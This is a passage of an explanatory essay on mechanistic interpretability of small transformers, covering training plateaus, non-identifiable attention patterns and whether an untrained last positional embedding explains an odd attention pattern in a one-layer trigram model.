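The trigram circuit can become a bigram circuit if the head that reads two places back writes nothing and the second layer doesn't use its output. In the example, C and E would then each score 5 and get about 0.49. Varre and colleagues show that the training gradient, which determines the next update, is nearly zero at this solution.

Their argument starts from the derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to any one parameter $\theta$. Write $p_\theta(s \mid x)$ for the probability that the model gives to token $s$ after the sequence $x$, and $p(s \mid x)$ for the true probability. Then

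$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \text{average over sequences of } \sum_s \big(p_\theta(s \mid x) - p(s \mid x)\big)\,\frac{\partial \log p_\theta(s \mid x)}{\partial \theta}.$$

The first factor is the model's error, and the second is its sensitivity to the parameter. Training changes the parameter only if the two are correlated across sequences.

Suppose that in one source of sequences, C follows B with probability 0.9 when A precedes B and 0.1 when D does, and the two cases are equally common. A model that knows only about B gives C a probability of 0.5, so its errors on C are −0.4 in the first case and +0.4 in the second. If increasing a parameter would raise the log-probability of C at the same rate in both cases, the errors cancel and training leaves the parameter unchanged. If the rates were 1 and 0.8, the average of error times rate would be −0.04, and training would change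 the parameter.

In general, the gradient is exactly zero if the sensitivities depend only on the source of the sequence and its last few tokens, and the model predicts the correct probabilities given those tokens. This is true even though older tokens contain further information.

A bigram solution meets the condition because the path to the older token is broken in two places. The inactive head writes nothing, and the second layer doesn't read from it. A small change to only one of these makes no difference, so training would have to change both together.

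The result is exact only in the limit of long sequences and large attention scores. The bound on the gradient has one term for the error in estimating probabilities from a finite sequence and another for attention that is not perfectly concentrated. Both terms shrink as the model approaches that limit, so Varre and colleagues call these solutions near-stationary. A near-stationary point is not necessarily a minimum, and they expect the curvature of the loss or the noise in training to push the model away eventually.

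### Two heads on the previous token

Varre and colleagues trained the two-layer model on sequences of 32 tokens from a vocabulary of five. At first, both heads in the first layer spread their attention evenly over all earlier tokens. Both then shifted their attention to the previous token, which began the long plateau in the loss mentioned earlier. The model became a trigram estimator only when one head shifted its attention one token further back.

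At this plateau, both heads are active and their outputs duplicate each other, so it differs slightly from the solution with an inactive head. Varre and colleagues argue from symmetry that this arrangement is also near-stationary. In the worked example, it would double the points for matching B, so C and E would each get almost exactly one half.

In five runs with different seeds, the heads never learned to find the token two places back first. Varre and colleagues conjecture that matching the current token is easier because the second layer already has it, whereas matching the one before requires a working head to fetch it. They saw similar stages in an ordinary attention-only transformer, although sometimes only one head had formed by the bigram plateau. When they added MLP layers, the bigram plateau disappeared, and a single head learned to attend to both earlier tokens after a plateau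 at the unigram solution. A bigram stage is common in these models but not inevitable, so someone studying a new architecture would have to check for it.

Edelman and colleagues had seen such stages a year earlier. They compared a model's predictions with each counting rule using KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. On two-token dependencies, the model moved from uniform guessing to unigrams and then to bigrams. A three-headed version trained on trigrams went through four stages, while models with one head per layer never predicted better than the bigram rule.

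They also found a pattern that the finished solution doesn't need. As the first layer learned to look one token back, it also began to favour looking back three, five or other odd numbers of tokens. They traced this to the statistics of randomly drawn Markov chains. If a two-state chain tends to alternate, the token three places back tends to match the one directly before, while the token two places back tends to differ from it. If the chain tends to repeat, tokens at every distance weakly tend to match the one directly before. Averaged over both kinds of chain, odd distances help a little and the effects of even distances cancel out.

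The odd distances are a by-product of learning the right distance. Edelman and colleagues observed them shortly before the loss fell for the second time, while the model was still improving, so they are evidence for temporary patterns more than for permanent leftovers.

### Stages in a one-layer model

These experiments used two layers and a new table for every sequence, neither of which is true of Pollak's model. Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026), in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, found similar stages in a setting closer to his, with a single layer and the same rule for generating the next token throughout training. The next token depended on the previous 12, divided into three groups of four, and more recent groups had more influence.

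All three heads began with uniform attention. By step 60 they all attended mainly to the most important group. By step 300 one had moved to the second group, and by step 1,000 each head had its own. The model's predictions went through the same sequence, first approaching those of a predictor that uses only the nearest group, then those of one that uses two groups, and then those of the full rule.

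Yüksel and colleagues also worked out how the remaining heads respond when one head leaves. The departing head starts to write information suited to the second group while still reading partly from the first, which adds errors to the output. The remaining heads learn to subtract these errors. Their attention hardly changes during this time, so an attention plot would not show what they had learned.

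When the researchers initialised all the heads identically in a simplified version of the model, the heads received identical updates and learned only the first pattern, however long training went on. Small random differences between the heads were enough to let the model get past that pattern. Models trained on less data also completed fewer stages. A model trained on 600 sequences still gave very little weight to the third group after it had begun to fit noise. So an incomplete pattern can be permanent, and longer training doesn't always show that a pattern is incomplete.

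Pollak's model has only one head, so it can't have two heads competing for the same token, but its training could still go through other kinds of stage. *Focus and Dilution* (2026) divides the training of a one-layer transformer on Markov data into four stages. In the middle two, attention first grows and then becomes more diluted. So even with a single attention block, the strength of a pattern can depend on when training stopped.

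### Starting points and learning rates

A model may also settle permanently on a worse solution because of its initial weights. *Attention with Markov* (Makkuva, Bondaschi and colleagues, 2024) studies a one-layer transformer on sequences of zeros and ones. Let $p$ be the probability of switching from 0 to 1 and $q$ the probability of switching from 1 to 0. The model needs only the current token to make the best possible prediction. But when $p + q$ is greater than 1 and the model uses the same weights for its embedding and unembedding, the loss has a bad local minimum, where no small change to the weights lowers it. At this minimum, the model's predictions don't depend on its input and only reflect how common each token is.

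With $p = 0.5$ and $q = 0.8$, the correct probability of a 1 after a 0 is 0.5, but the trained model gave 0.38 everywhere. With separate embedding and unembedding weights, it learned the right answer. With $p = 0.2$ and $q = 0.3$, it learned the right answer either way.

In *Local to Global* (2024), Makkuva, Bondaschi and colleagues explained the difference by reducing the model to two numbers, $e$ for the scale of the embedding and $w$ for the weights of the MLP. (They first set the contribution of attention to zero, since it is close to zero in trained models of this kind, and treated the general case separately.) The correct solutions form a curve:

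$$e^2\,(1 + 2w|w|) = \ln\frac{(1-p)(1-q)}{pq}.$$

For $p = 0.5$ and $q = 0.8$ the right-hand side is −1.39, so $w$ must be below about −0.71. The usual small random initialisation puts both numbers near zero, on the side where the bad minima are. For $p = 0.2$ and $q = 0.3$ the right-hand side is 2.23, so the correct solutions are on the same side as the starting point and the bad minima are on the other.

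Makkuva and colleagues also proved that when training takes very small steps, the quantity $e^2 - w^2 - \text{sign}(w)\ln|w|$ stays constant. A model that reaches the curve of correct solutions therefore still carries a number fixed by its initialisation, which is a clear trace of the kind of history Saphra emphasises. But models at every point on the curve make the same predictions, so this number doesn't affect how the model behaves.

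The same caution applies to the attention in these models. When Makkuva and colleagues examined models that had solved the task with $p = 0.2$ and $q = 0.3$, the attention output was about 1% as long as the vector it was added to. The current token was available without attention. A plot of the attention weights would still have shown some pattern, but one with almost no effect.

Their next experiment is closer to Pollak's, because the model has to attend to the previous token. They made the next token depend on the previous token and not on the current one. Transformers of every depth they tried failed to learn this and predicted from token frequencies instead. When they limited attention to the most recent 40 tokens, the one-layer model succeeded, but with a limit of 100 it failed. Unrestricted attention could ignore the distant tokens, so the difficulty probably lies in training and not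 in what the model can represent. Pollak's sequences have only 50 tokens, which may have helped, although his task differs in too many other ways for a direct comparison.

In 2023, Anthropic's researchers at first mistook an optimisation problem for a new kind of computation. They had trained a one-layer toy model on datasets of different sizes. It memorised the data when trained on up to about 1,000 examples, and learned the general features behind the data when trained on more than about 10,000. They could not work out what it was doing in between, and worried that it might be a counterexample to their theory that networks store features in superposition.

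They then trained the model at several learning rates, which set the size of each update, and compared the losses. Memorising gave the lowest training loss up to about 500,000 examples, far more than the number at which the original models had stopped memorising. The strange middle regime was largely a failure of optimisation. Better-trained models in that range memorised clusters of related examples instead of individual ones. It also follows that many of the original models that had learned general features had not reached the lowest available training loss, so optimisation had shaped their sensible-looking results too.

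Anthropic's researchers attributed the problem to the model's low hidden dimension and expected it to be less common in realistic models. They reported this in an informal note, and their model was not a trigram transformer. Still, the explanation raises a concern about toy models in general, because researchers keep them small to make them easy to read, and small models can be harder to train well.

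### Transitional patterns that do useful work

The plateaus show that a clean attention pattern can belong to an unfinished solution, but such a pattern can still be useful. In the in-context task, the move to previous-token attention lets the model improve from unigram to bigram predictions, and one of the two heads keeps attending to the previous token in the finished trigram circuit. The bigram solution is therefore a task circuit, though an incomplete one. The duplicate head's role is more doubtful, since one head alone can support the same rule.

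The stages also depend on the data. Edelman and colleagues changed their Markov chains so that token frequencies no longer helped with prediction. The models then spent little time at the unigram stage and learned the bigram rule faster, even when tested on the original data. If the plateau had come from the optimiser alone, changing the data should not have shortened it. The experiment also suggests that the unigram solution delays learning of the bigram rule, so models do not always need to pass through a useful stage to reach a better one.

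Theoretical results differ on when previous-token attention begins. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) analyses a simplified transformer whose positional parameters all start at zero, and finds that the first gradient step favours the previous token over every other. In Edelman and colleagues' minimal model, the first step favours the current token, and only the second favours the previous one. These results don't conflict, because the two models are simplified differently. In both, the preference comes from the gradient on the training data, since the starting values favour no position.

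An "optimisation artefact", in the sense of an unfinished stage of training, can therefore be something the model learned from the task, which makes it hard to sort patterns into learned circuits and accidents. The odd-distance pattern, for example, helps slightly on the training data, but the best solution doesn't use it.

### Checkpoints and loss baselines

Loss baselines can show which stage a model has reached. The experimenter compares the model's loss with that of each k-gram estimator on the same sequences. A model whose loss matches the bigram estimator's has probably not learned the trigram rule, even if its attention pattern suggests that it has.

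For short sequences, the baselines need a constant added to every count. A sequence of 32 tokens from a vocabulary of five contains only 30 pairs that have a token after them, and there are 25 possible pairs, so most pairs appear once or twice. Raw counts would often give zero probability to the token that actually comes next, making the loss infinite. In Varre and colleagues' experiment, the right constant is 0.5 because of the distribution they drew the probabilities from. If a pair has appeared once, followed by C, then C gets 1.5/3.5, or 0.43, and each of the other four tokens gets 0.14. A perfect trigram predictor is therefore much less confident here than raw counts suggest.

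Two models can make different mistakes and still have the same average loss, so matching losses do not prove that their predictions match. Edelman and colleagues compared whole output distributions, which is stronger evidence. Yüksel and colleagues did the same and also compared against a transformer trained with access to only the nearest tokens. These comparisons show which information the predictions use, but not which heads supply it. According to Varre and colleagues, nobody knows exactly which estimator a transformer learns on sequences of finite length, even at the end of training.

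The same approach works for a fixed list of trigrams. The figures below use the earlier illustrative rate, with about 70 equally common trigrams, and assume each Y belongs to only one of them.

| Predictor | Probability of Z after X and Y | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform guessing | 0.01 | 4.32 |
| Uses Y only | 0.06 | 4.27 |
| Uses X and Y | 0.80 | 4.13 |
| Pollak's attention-only model | 0.71 | 4.18 |
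| Pollak's full model | 0.80 | 4.16 |

Both of Pollak's models have moved well beyond using Y alone. The exact baselines depend on the number of trigrams, but an average probability of 0.71 would be hard to explain if the models didn't use X. In this task, the partial solution of using Y alone requires no attention to other positions, so the previous-token attention at ordinary Ys does not reflect a bigram plateau like the one in the in-context experiments. We can't infer anything about the last position from the average loss, because that position contributes at most one prediction in 50.

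Checkpoints could show when the last position began to attend to its neighbour. If the pattern came and went while the loss at other positions kept falling, it would look like a transitional stage. If it survived longer training at several learning rates, it would be less likely to result from unfinished training, though the identical heads in Yüksel and colleagues' work show that some incomplete solutions never change. The experimenter could also check whether the positional vector for the last position had changed at all since initialisation.

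Timing alone would not distinguish a learned response from a training artefact. Small random weights usually produce nearly uniform attention, so at the start the last position would probably give its neighbour a weight of about 0.02, whatever its positional vector. As training enlarges the query and key matrices to recognise trigrams, any chance match between that vector and the neighbouring key would grow too. The pattern at the last position could then appear at the same checkpoint as the trigram circuit, whether it was a learned response or an artefact.

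## The case that attention patterns do not identify the mechanism

It makes sense to ask whether an attention pattern is part of a learned circuit or an artefact of training only if the task requires a particular pattern. On some tasks, models with very different attention patterns perform equally well, so a pattern that looks wrong may be as good a solution as the expected one.

### Nested brackets

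The main evidence comes from strings of brackets. A Dyck language consists of all strings whose brackets nest properly, so "( [ ] )" belongs to it and "( [ ) ]" does not. A bounded Dyck language also limits the depth of nesting. To predict the next bracket, a model must track the most recent bracket still open, because no other can close first. Wen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, used this task to find what all transformers that solve it have in common. They call methods "myopic" if they examine one component at a time, such as a single head or weight matrix.

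Their theorem starts from the fact that a completed pair of brackets has no effect on what can come next. It concerns a two-layer transformer with a "minimal" first layer, which passes on only the type and depth of each bracket. The second layer then has to satisfy a balance condition, under which the contributions of an opening bracket and its partner cancel. Leaving aside some details of normalisation,

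$$e^{\text{score of opening}}\, v_{\text{opening}} + e^{\text{score of closing}}\, v_{\text{closing}} = 0,$$

where the scores are those that go into the softmax and each $v$ is a value vector. The condition applies to attention and values multiplied together, so it leaves the attention largely free as long as the values compensate.

Suppose a model reads the prefix "( [ ] (" and its value vectors have one coordinate for each depth. A round opening bracket writes +1 at its own depth, and a square one writes −1. Closing brackets write the opposite sign, scaled to compensate for the attention they get.

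| | ( | [ | ] | ( | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal attention | 0.25 × (1, 0) | 0.25 × (0, −1) | 0.25 × (0, 1) | 0.25 × (0, 1) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| More attention to openings | 0.3 × (1, 0) | 0.3 × (0, −1) | 0.1 × (0, 3) | 0.3 × (0, 1) | (0.3, 0.3) |

In both rows the square brackets cancel, and the two positive signs show that a round bracket is open at each depth, so the next bracket to close must be a round one. The head in the first pattern attends to everything equally, and someone looking at it might conclude that it does nothing, although it alone tracks the open brackets.

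Wen and colleagues prove that uniform attention in the second layer is enough to solve the task. They also show that a single layer's attention can be nearly random while the network still works.

Training might never produce a solution that exists in theory, so they also trained 40 models from different seeds on strings with two types of bracket, nested up to four deep and shorter than 28 symbols. Each model had two layers with one head and a width of 50, and reached at least 97% accuracy. The researchers then ran the models on the same prefix and measured how much their attention patterns differed. The average difference was 2.20 in one set of models and 2.27 in another, compared with 2.85 between randomly generated tables whose rows sum to one.

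Random tables spread their weight fairly evenly, so two sharp patterns that disagree can differ by more than 2.85. Each trained pattern may therefore have been quite orderly, but one model's pattern would have been little help in predicting another's.

In models with a minimal first layer, the difference fell to 0.24. The balance condition still allows many patterns in these models, but training evidently reached similar ones each time. Much of the variety in the standard models therefore seems to come from the freedom of the first layer, and a one-layer trigram model doesn't have that freedom.

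### Different patterns with the same output

The algebra behind these results also applies to a single head, where adding a constant to all the scores at one position leaves the attention weights there unchanged. For example, scores of 2, 0 and 0 give weights of 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, and so do scores of 7, 5 and 5.

There is a similar ambiguity in the four tables of token and position terms that make up a trigram head's scores. Adding a vector $w$ to every token embedding and subtracting it from every positional embedding changes nothing the model computes, because each input is the sum of one of each. But all four tables change. In the token–token table, the entry for Y reading X gains one amount that depends only on Y, another that depends only on X, and a constant. These cancel if an analyst takes the difference between Y's entries for X and some other token, then subtracts the same difference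 for another reading token. The analyst can rely on the result, but a single large entry may only reflect how training happened to divide the input between tokens and positions.

Even when the weights themselves differ, the head's output can be identical. Let each row of a matrix be the vector that a position would contribute if it received all the attention. Then, for example,

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&1\\0&2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0&0.5\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&1\\0&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

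Two heads can write the same output even if one attends only to the middle token and the other gives it no weight. (A softmax weight can't be exactly zero, but it can be as close as we like.) The simplest case is two positions with the same value vector. If a filler token appears twice and the head's values depend only on the token, attention can move between the two copies without changing the output. The vectors can also differ in a direction that doesn't affect the prediction. If one position contributes (1, 5) and another (1, −3), and the prediction depends only on the first coordinate, moving weight between them doesn't change the prediction.

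Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, worked out how common this is. They call attention weights identifiable if the head's output determines them uniquely. A head of dimension $d$ can write in at most $d$ independent directions, so once a position reads from $n > d$ tokens, some of their vectors must be combinations of others. There are then at least $n - d$ independent ways to change the weights without changing the output. Requiring the weights to keep summing to one removes at most one of these, leaving at least

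$$n - d - 1.$$

The last position in Pollak's model attends to 50 tokens through a 16-dimensional head, so its attention pattern can change in at least 33 independent ways without changing the head's output. The same calculation guarantees an alternative pattern only from the eighteenth token onwards, though earlier tokens may have one by coincidence.

Brunner and colleagues proposed removing the part of the pattern that has no effect on the output, and called the remainder effective attention. In the example above, the weights can move in the direction (1, −2, 1) without changing the output. Removing that component from either pattern leaves one third on each token, so the apparent difference between the two heads disappears. They tested this on BERT, a language model whose heads have 64 dimensions. Raw and effective attention were identical for texts of fewer than 64 tokens and became less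 correlated as texts grew longer. In the middle layers, raw attention peaked on the separator token, but effective attention did not. Earlier researchers had interpreted that peak as a way for heads to do nothing.

Effective attention weights can be negative, so they do not always form a probability distribution as ordinary attention weights do. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes another projection, "efficient" attention, which is also identifiable but is still a probability distribution.

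However, the 33 directions overstate the ambiguity of a sharp pattern, because no weight can fall below zero and a position with almost no attention can lose almost none. If one token has all the weight, an alternative exists only if that token's vector is a weighted average of the others. With 50 unrelated vectors in 16 dimensions, this would be rare. A head that puts 0.92 on X therefore allows a much smaller range of alternatives than one that spreads its attention, unless the vectors are closely related.

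### Which alternatives count

An older dispute about attention in text classifiers was over whether an alternative attention pattern matters if the model would never produce it. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, mostly studied recurrent networks that read a text word by word and then use attention to combine the results. One of their networks attended strongly to "waste" in a negative film review. Jain and Wallace found other weights that favoured entirely different words and gave essentially the same prediction. Randomly shuffling the weights for that review changed the prediction by a median of only 0.006. They argued that if both patterns lead to the same prediction, neither can be the reason for it.

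Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had detached the attention weights from the parameters that compute them. Jain and Wallace had chosen a new attention pattern for each text without showing that any one model would produce all the patterns. The existence of another explanation also doesn't make the first one false.

Wiegreffe and Pinter then searched more strictly for alternatives by training whole models to match the original predictions while attending differently. On four datasets they found models that classified about as well as the originals with clearly different attention, although changing the attention usually moved the predictions further from the originals than Jain and Wallace's method had suggested. On two other datasets, a model forced to attend uniformly did nearly as well as one with learned attention. They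 concluded that these datasets were poor test cases because models didn't need learned attention to do well on them.

The same requirement reduces the freedom that Brunner and colleagues found. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) counts an alternative pattern only if the head's own query and key computation can produce it. In Pollak's model, if the keys and values stay fixed, the last position can change its pattern only through the 16 numbers in its query. Keeping the head's output the same generally imposes 16 conditions on those 16 numbers, so the pattern usually can't change gradually while the output stays the same. The 33 directions still exist, but changing the query can't move the weights along them.

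The keys and values also change between training runs, which restores more freedom. The algebra therefore leaves us less certain about how the next trained model will behave than about how this one does.

Jain and Wallace also found that attention agreed much better with other measures of importance in networks where each position held information about only its own word. On film reviews, the average correlation was about 0.65 in these simpler networks and 0.37 in recurrent ones. A one-layer transformer is like the simpler networks in this respect.

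### Counting explanations for one network

Even for a single set of weights, several explanations may pass the same test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted such explanations in a network they had trained to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The network has no attention, but with two hidden layers of three neurons each, it is small enough to search exhaustively.

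They first found 85 circuits, meaning parts of the network that still compute XOR perfectly when everything else is removed. For each circuit, they then counted the ways to assign every neuron a logic gate that fitted its activity. The average was 535.8 per circuit, giving 45,543 explanations in all.

They also worked in reverse, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching the network for places that could implement them. A place counted as a match only if it responded correctly when they substituted internal values from other inputs. They found matches for both algorithms, 159 distinct placements in total, even after discarding any placement contained in a larger one.

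As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by the circuit method rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. In a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These numbers may overstate the problem. A part of the network that can compute XOR on its own is not necessarily the part that the whole network relies on, and many of the circuits may differ only by a few connections that have no effect. XOR also has only four input combinations, apart from the small amount of noise that the researchers added, so many gates can fit a neuron's activity. Pollak's model has thousands of possible token pairs, which give a false explanation many more chances to fail. Even so, the numbers are a reason not to stop at the first circuit that works. Méloux and colleagues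 also found that preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the choice to one.

By contrast, training the same small network to compute several logic gates at once significantly reduced the number of explanations, up to four gates. A plausible reason is that each extra task uses some of the spare capacity that would otherwise support redundant circuits.

### How much freedom the trigram task leaves

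An analyst can work out what a particular model does even if other models solve the same task differently. They can read the model's weights, then change its attention to check that reading. Wen and colleagues object to inferring the mechanism from isolated parts, but they allow that a full analysis of one model's circuit may succeed.

A one-layer model without an MLP also has fewer options than their two-layer models. Suppose position $t$ holds Y, and we change the token before it from X to X′ while leaving the rest of the sequence alone. Y's query doesn't change, and neither does anything at the other positions, so they keep the same proportions of attention among themselves. Let $u$ be their average contribution in those proportions, $T_X$ and $T_{X'}$ the contributions of the two previous tokens, and $w$ and $w'$ the attention they receive. The head's output then changes by

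$$w\,(T_X - u) - w'\,(T_{X'} - u).$$

If both weights are zero, this difference is zero, and the model makes the same prediction after either token. So a one-layer, one-head model without an MLP can't learn the trigram unless it attends to the previous token in at least one of the two cases.

The task doesn't determine how strong that attention is. A weight of 0.09 has the same effect as a weight of 0.9 if $T_X - u$ is ten times as long, and a cut-off of 0.2 would miss the smaller weight. The task also doesn't determine what the head does after a wrong predecessor. The head could always attend to the previous token, with X and Y each adding 3.5 to the logit of Z. Z would then get a probability of 0.94 after the correct pair, but 0.31 after Y with a wrong predecessor, where it should get about 0.01. Pollak's match between attention and correct predictions rules out this constant previous-token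 head in the model he checked. An MLP could correct the excess probability, though, so models with an MLP have more ways to solve the task.

With only one trigram to learn, the head could even work in reverse, ignoring X and attending to every wrong predecessor to cancel a prediction of Z that comes directly from Y. This would work badly for a long list of trigrams. The head's output depends on the token it attends to and not on Y, so it would have to suppress the endings of many trigrams at once, even where they are as likely as any other token. A long list therefore favours attention to X, although the head may still work by cancelling, as in the two-head solutions to skip-trigrams.

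This applies to the last position only if training scored a prediction there, because the attention pattern at an unscored position doesn't affect the loss.

Training the trigram model from 40 seeds, as Wen and colleagues did with brackets, would show how much the task constrains the learned solution. The comparison across seeds should include the value vectors and treat the Ys of planted trigrams, ordinary filler and the last position separately, because filler would dominate an average over the whole table. Repeating the runs with longer lists of trigrams would test whether the range of solutions narrows as the model has less spare capacity.

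If the runs agreed at the planted Ys but not at the last position, the pattern at the last position would probably depend on chance features of each run. If they agreed at the last position too, the cause would have to be something common to all the runs. It could be the trigram circuit itself or the shared method of cutting and scoring sequences.

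## Did the data format produce the pattern?

The last position is the obvious place to look for an effect of the data format in Pollak's model, because a training script with only 49 targets for 50 outputs may exclude the last output from the loss.

### A vector that training never changes

Let $\ell_t$ be the loss on the output at position $t$, and let $p_{50}$ be the positional embedding of slot 50. If the script drops the final output, the training loss is

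$$L = \frac{1}{49}\sum_{t=1}^{49} \ell_t.$$

The vector $p_{50}$ enters the model in only one place, as part of the input at position 50. The causal mask lets the output at position $t$ depend only on inputs 1 to $t$, so the fiftieth output is the only one that $p_{50}$ can affect. The sum stops at 49. Therefore

$$\frac{\partial \ell_t}{\partial p_{50}} = 0 \ \text{ for every } t \le 49, \quad \text{and so} \quad \frac{\partial L}{\partial p_{50}} = 0.$$

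This gradient is exactly zero on every batch, whatever the tokens and the other weights are. Noise can eventually push a model off a bigram plateau, where the gradient is only close to zero, but it can't move $p_{50}$.

Plain gradient descent leaves the vector at its random starting value. So does Adam, a common optimiser for small transformers, because it computes each step from running averages of past gradients and these stay at zero. The exception is weight decay, which shrinks parameters a little at every step. In the AdamW version of the optimiser, with learning rate $\eta_t$ and decay strength $\lambda$, the vector after $T$ steps is

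$$p_{50}^{(T)} = p_{50}^{(0)} \prod_{t=1}^{T} (1 - \eta_t \lambda).$$

Every entry shrinks by the same factor, so the vector gets shorter but keeps its direction. With a learning rate of 0.001, a decay of 0.01 and 10,000 steps, it loses about 10% of its length. With a decay of 1 it practically vanishes. (Some optimisers add the decay to the gradient instead, and Adam's rescaling can then change the direction too.)

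Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*, tested the same formula on the token embeddings of OLMoE-1B-7B, an open language model. They found 251 tokens whose embeddings had shrunk almost to zero, and none of these tokens appeared in a 364-million-token sample of the training data. All but one of the 251 embeddings had nearly the same length, about $3 \times 10^{-12}$, which is consistent with the decay expected from the training schedule. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) uses this effect to find tokens that hardly occurred in training. An unusually short input embedding suggests such a token if the model has separate input and output embeddings and applies weight decay to the input ones.

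GPT-2 has learned positional embeddings like Pollak's, and its last slot is odd too. *GPT-2′s positional embedding matrix is a helix* shows that most of the embeddings lie on a helix, but the last one is an outlier, which it leaves unexplained. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) reports an irregularity at the same slot in the position–position part of the attention scores. Its tentative explanation is that GPT-2 accepts 1,024 tokens and training never scored a prediction of the 1,025th.

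A format can also train every position, but some less than others. In *A Frustratingly Easy Improvement for Position Embeddings via Random Padding* (2023), short texts ended in padding, and the position embeddings there received no updates. When the researchers fine-tuned a model to find answers in a text, the first position embedding changed at every step and the last at only 62.58% of steps. The model scored 65.36% on answers in the first quarter of the positions and 57.03% on those in the last quarter. The paper notes that this comparison isn't strictly fair, since the questions in the two groups differ.

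Pollak's log doesn't show how he cut the sequences. If his script drew 51 tokens, fed in the first 50 and scored all 50 outputs, it would have trained slot 50 like any other slot.

### Three explanations of the last position

Pollak suggested two causes for the pattern, a prefix pair that happens to end the sequence and an untrained positional embedding. An intermediate possibility is that training scored the last output, but its target never completed a trigram because the generator placed only whole trigrams inside the 50 tokens. Pollak did not run the checks that would distinguish these explanations. The predictions below come from analysing the architecture, not from reported results.

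| | Prefix pair at the end | Slot never trained | Slot scored, but no trigram to complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance of the embedding from its initial value | Similar to other slots | Zero, apart from weight decay | Above zero |
| Attention without a prefix pair | Mostly on the slot's own token | Depends on a random vector and the trained keys | Wherever it doesn't harm the prediction |
| Other seeds | Same response to the same pairs | Favoured slot changes by chance | May recur if the format favours one solution |
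| After swapping in positions from mid-sequence | Pattern remains when a pair is present | Pattern disappears without a pair | Pattern disappears without a pair |

The distance from the initial value is the easiest of these measurements to make if the experimenter saved the starting weights or can recreate them from the seed. It separates an untrained slot from a scored one. Without the starting weights, the length of the vector is a weaker clue. If the 32 entries started with a standard deviation of 0.02, an untrained vector would have a length of about 0.11, and trained vectors would probably be longer.

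The prefix-pair explanation holds only if training scored slot 50 on complete trigrams. A trigram head uses the position–position term of its attention score to check that X is adjacent to Y, and slot 50 has to learn its own part of that check. If $p_{50}$ is untrained, the head may still recognise X from its token, but an X ten places back could attract as much attention as one immediately before Y. A fair test of this explanation would therefore use sequences that end in Y, with X immediately before it in some and further back in others.

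If the target at slot 50 is always random, the best output there is a uniform distribution, even after X and Y. Training then pushes the model to stop predicting Z there after a prefix pair. Attending to X would raise the loss, unless the head writes nothing useful when it does. But this pressure is weak. Even with 277 different prefix pairs, assigning Z a probability of 0.80 at that slot after each pair would add only about 0.0015 to the average loss.

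A test for a prefix pair should move both tokens together. If only slot 50 receives the positional embedding of slot 30, its query will match slot 29, and the adjacency check will fail even if X and Y are side by side. The easiest way to move both is to feed the model only the last 30 tokens, which puts the final two in slots 29 and 30. If the final token still attends to its neighbour when there is a prefix pair, and not otherwise, the trigram circuit explains the attention in that position.

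A comment in Pollak's code labels the two excluded positions "bos and eos", the usual abbreviations for beginning-of-sequence and end-of-sequence markers. If the last position always held an end marker, no prefix pair could end there, and Pollak's first guess would be wrong. But the labels may only be loose names for the first and last positions.

### Why the neighbour?

An untrained embedding alone gives no reason to prefer the immediately preceding token. Because $p_{50}$ had no effect on training, its random value is independent of all the trained weights. Its starting distribution is normally symmetric around zero, so $p_{50}$ and $-p_{50}$ are equally likely. If $M$ is the combined query and key matrix, the vector changes the difference between the positional scores of slots 49 and 20 by

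$$p_{50}^\top M\,(p_{49} - p_{20}).$$

This changes sign when $p_{50}$ does, so the random vector is as likely to favour slot 20 as slot 49. The same argument applies to the tokens in those slots. One model might favour the neighbouring slot by chance, but chance should not produce the same preference across models with different seeds.

*Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) proves a related result for slots beyond the longest training sequence. The embeddings of those slots also have zero gradient, and on average the model's attention favours none of them. In Pollak's case, though, the reading slot may be untrained, while the slots it reads from were trained.

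Training could have made slot 49 attractive in a way that only shows up at slot 50. Because the final output is dropped, slot 49 is the only scored position that can read slot 49, whereas 30 scored positions can read slot 20. Suppose the head attends to its own token by default. Training then raises the score with which slot 49 reads itself, and one way to do that is to make $p_{49}$ attractive to almost any token. Doing the same for slot 20 would increase the loss, because it would also draw attention from 29 later scored positions. The loss doesn't capture this side effect for slot 49, since the only later position is slot 50, which isn't scored.

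Even a modest preference could be enough. Suppose every token gives slot 49 an extra 3 points, and all the other scores at slot 50 are zero because its own vector contributes nothing. Slot 49 then gets a weight of

$$\frac{e^3}{e^3 + 49} \approx 0.29,$$

which is above Pollak's cut-off. With 5 points it gets 0.75. The self-score could be missing at slot 50 if earlier positions get theirs from a match between their own positional vectors.

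If this conjecture is right, attention to slot 49 should recur across seeds, and it should fall if the experimenter gives the token in slot 49 another slot's embedding while leaving $p_{50}$ unchanged. A chance match would give no reason to expect either result. The conjecture would also explain why an untrained last position attends to its neighbour more than to its own token.

Pollak saw the pattern only "some of the time". A score that depended on position alone would give the same result in every sequence, so the tokens must matter too. Position could still be a cause, because the tokens can add to or subtract from a constant preference for slot 49.

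### Counting accidental prefix pairs

If the list contains $N$ trigrams with different prefix pairs, and the last two tokens are independent and uniformly random, the chance that they form one of those pairs is

$$\frac{N}{V^2}.$$

For 70 trigrams and a vocabulary of 75, this is 1.2%. The 277 trigrams implied by Pollak's accuracy figures would give 277/5,625, or about 4.9%, if they are all distinct. It is unclear from the log whether they are distinct or are occurrences in an evaluation batch, with the same trigram counted several times.

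A rate of 4.9% is about one sequence in 20, which would fit "some of the time" better than "quite often", but the wording is too vague to settle the matter. A few lines of code could count the sequences where the last position attends to its neighbour and check how many of them end in a listed pair.

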